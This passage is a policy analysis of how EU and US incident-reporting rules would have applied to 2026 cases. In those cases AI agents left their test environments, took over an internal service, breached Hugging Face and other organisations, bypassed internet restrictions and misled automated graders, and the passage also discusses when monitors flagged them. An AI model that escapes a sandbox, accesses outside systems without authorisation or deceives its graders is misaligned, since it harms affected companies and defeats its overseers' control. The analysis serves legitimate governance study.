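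OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. When it replayed the July activity, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is weak evidence because OpenAI designed the system after the incident and knew what it had to find. A live case in September is more convincing, because the system flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But OpenAI's staff had also received alerts in June and July, and the agents still breached Hugging Face because nobody acted firmly enough on those alerts.

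If the Code's five-day limit had applied from 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over the internal service, OpenAI would have had to report by 10 July, one day before the break-in began. The AI Office could not have ordered OpenAI to do anything, because its powers did not begin until three weeks later. Any benefit from the deadline would therefore have depended on what OpenAI's own staff noticed while writing the report. This also assumes that the takeover was a serious incident and that EU law covers models in testing, and lawyers dispute the second point.

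### Testing incidents and duties tied to sale

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty to report serious incidents under Article 55 of the EU AI Act begins when a provider places a model on the market. OpenAI says a research model it never intended to sell was mainly responsible for the breach. On that reading, the duty did not cover the main model in the best-documented AI incident of the year.

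Küsters reaches a similar conclusion in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, based on Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called the breach a turning point and a sign of a blind spot in AI policy, because it arose in internal testing.

The exemption may not apply, however, because it does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and agents that enter another company's live servers are arguably operating in such conditions. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that according to a Commission official, the Act can apply if a model breaks out of testing and affects the EU market. Besides the research model, the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which Stan describes as OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI had to report serious incidents involving it to the AI Office, but a court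 would have to decide whether that duty covered a copy under test with some of its safeguards switched off.

Anthropic's cases raise the same problem. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A monitoring duty that begins when a model is sold would therefore have missed at least the internal one.

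California's SB 53 applies as soon as a developer begins to train a frontier model, whether or not the model is sold. But the Hugging Face breach may not meet the law's definition of an incident. It caused no known death or injury, and no one has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion. That leaves the category for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's technical report says the models tried to mislead automated graders about how they had found their answers, but it describes little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, as the category requires.

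The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the breach met the definitions in the California, New York and Illinois statutes. New York's duty had not yet taken effect. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to submit regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal models. California may have learned something about the research model from these summaries, but probably months later and without details of the breach.

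A wider definition would still leave some disputes about what counts. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the phrase "loss of human control", saying that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward on a task that OpenAI had given the models (quoted in Common Dreams, *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*). A company's lawyers could use her technical point to argue that the company never lost control. The FRONTIER Act counts loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so its reach would depend partly on how officials answered that argument.

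The EU's definition of an incident is fairly broad but may not cover models before sale. California's law covers those models but defines incidents so narrowly that a break-in at another company may not qualify. A legislature could close both gaps by starting the duty during training and counting unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems as an incident, whatever the damage.

If a higher compute threshold had limited monitoring duties to models much larger than those of mid-2026, the duties would probably have covered neither of the models that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

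### Which incidents the companies reported

OpenAI had notified the European Commission of the Hugging Face breach by 23 July. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed this in Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* but gave no details. As a later case shows, a notification may be less than the formal incident report that Article 55 requires.

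That case is the RubyGems incident, named after a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it.

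OpenAI filed a report on the German wiki, but Regnier would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay". A report filed in June would suggest that the duty worked and only the public learned of the incident late. If OpenAI filed it in September, as the story was becoming public, the AI Office found out about as late as everyone else.

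The two decisions are hard to reconcile. A wiki full of unwanted messages seems a fairly minor harm, yet OpenAI reported it formally. It may have considered the RubyGems incident less serious, or outside the Act, or it may have become more cautious once the wiki story attracted attention. Companies need clearer guidance on what counts as serious. Without it, the reports the AI Office receives will reflect each company's legal advice as well as what happened.

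Anthropic also informed the Commission about its three breaches. Any reports to California remain confidential.

### What the EU knew before the public did

Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from "a corporate blog post". *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports the remark in Chinese and adds that he wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

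Commission officials, however, told reporters on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both accounts could be true if Benifei meant Parliament or the EU's public institutions in general. OpenAI connected the breach to its agents on 20 July and published on 21 July, so any private warning about that connection came at most about a day before publication.

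Even if Benifei was wrong about who heard first, his complaint has some merit. Hugging Face's 16 July announcement did not name OpenAI, and the AI Office had no legal power that month to demand documents from the company, so it depended on what OpenAI chose to reveal and when. The Office later judged the documents OpenAI had volunteered insufficient and sent formal questions.

### The case for voluntary disclosure

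Supporters of voluntary disclosure can point to much of the same evidence. Once OpenAI had traced the breach, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next, on 21 July. SB 53 would have given it 15 days, until 4 August, and the Code's cybersecurity deadline five, until 25 July. No deadline in either set of rules would have made the public announcement come sooner. Anthropic also searched its old test runs and published what it found.

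OpenAI has since adopted a much wider definition than SB 53's. Its framework of 16 September covers unauthorised actions and attempts to evade oversight even where they cause no harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Larger investigations, especially those involving other organisations, can take longer. Meeting these targets would be a considerable improvement, since of the first six cases, even the one OpenAI found on 9 August was published 38 days later, or about 27 business days.

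UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes Laseter, who wants policy to maximise rapid disclosure and warns that rules that unintentionally discourage voluntary reporting could leave both government and industry knowing less. For example, if a company fears a fine for every incident it admits, its lawyers may advise it to investigate less and publish later. The Code tries to reduce that fear by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

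Voluntary disclosure depended heavily on chance. Hugging Face, the victim, announced the breach before OpenAI did, and Anthropic's review apparently followed OpenAI's announcement. If Hugging Face had been a small firm without a capable security team, OpenAI might still have found the breach from its alert of 19 July, but Anthropic might not have searched its records that month. David Krueger, founder of the campaign group Evitable, said of OpenAI, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it," according to Common Dreams.

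OpenAI also decided what outsiders could examine. It invited staff from METR, the testing organisation, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the resulting report, describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. It states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

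Their inquiry covered a limited period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, but the web version of the report by Wijk and colleagues gives 26 June to 13 July. Both ranges leave out the signs in May and the week after the break-in, when OpenAI worked out what had happened. The evidence for when the company knew, or could have known, therefore comes mainly from its own account. That account is often unflattering to the company, which makes it more believable, but nobody independent has checked it.

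METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, though narrower early investigations could give the public the basic facts sooner. An incident form could alert a regulator that an investigation is needed, but it cannot replace one.

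### What a few cases can show

The Hugging Face breach is a single case, but it is documented well enough to show that models of the present scale can cause an incident at another company without anyone intending it. The Anthropic cases make it unlikely that the cause was peculiar to OpenAI. If monitoring should wait until models can do this, that condition has already been met. The damage was limited, though. OpenAI describes access to some private data and code at Hugging Face, which is serious for the company but far from a catastrophe. The breach is therefore more direct evidence for monitoring today's models for unauthorised access than for predictions about weapons or mass casualties.

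The disclosed cases do not reveal how often such incidents happen. OpenAI said as much about its six smaller ones. Anthropic's review comes closest to a rate because it includes a total:

3 / 140,000 ≈ 1 in 47,000 test runs

With only three cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000 runs, even if the runs were independent and the review missed nothing. The runs were probably not independent, since a fault in a shared test environment can affect many of them at once. The figure also comes from one company's tests, so it is weak evidence about the rate when customers use the same models.

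Incident rates also depend on the unit counted. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the joint investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents used the unapproved message board between 7 and 13 July. A regulator could record this as one incident or as misconduct by many agents, and the resulting rates would be very different. Companies would have to use the same unit before anyone could compare their rates.

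The delays also can't show whether a legal duty makes companies disclose incidents faster. OpenAI and Anthropic were subject to California's law throughout the year, so there is no similar company without a duty to compare them with. A comparison over time looks promising at first, because OpenAI took 114 days to publish the cases it discovered on 25 May but apparently no more than five to report the September incident that its monitoring caught within 15 minutes. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) dates what appears to be the same incident to 20 September, and OpenAI had reported it by 25 September.

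The AI Office gained its enforcement powers between OpenAI's discovery of those cases in May and the September incident, but by then OpenAI had also rebuilt its monitoring and promised faster publication, a senator had opened an inquiry, and journalists were watching closely. Any of these could explain the improvement.

The dates suggest that a reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would have saved little time in the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, because most of the delay came before the company knew. A duty to search logs regularly might have found Anthropic's April breach in May. A deadline would have mattered more for the Medicare portal and the six smaller cases, which OpenAI knew about for weeks or months, but only if the law counted them as incidents and specified which authority to notify.
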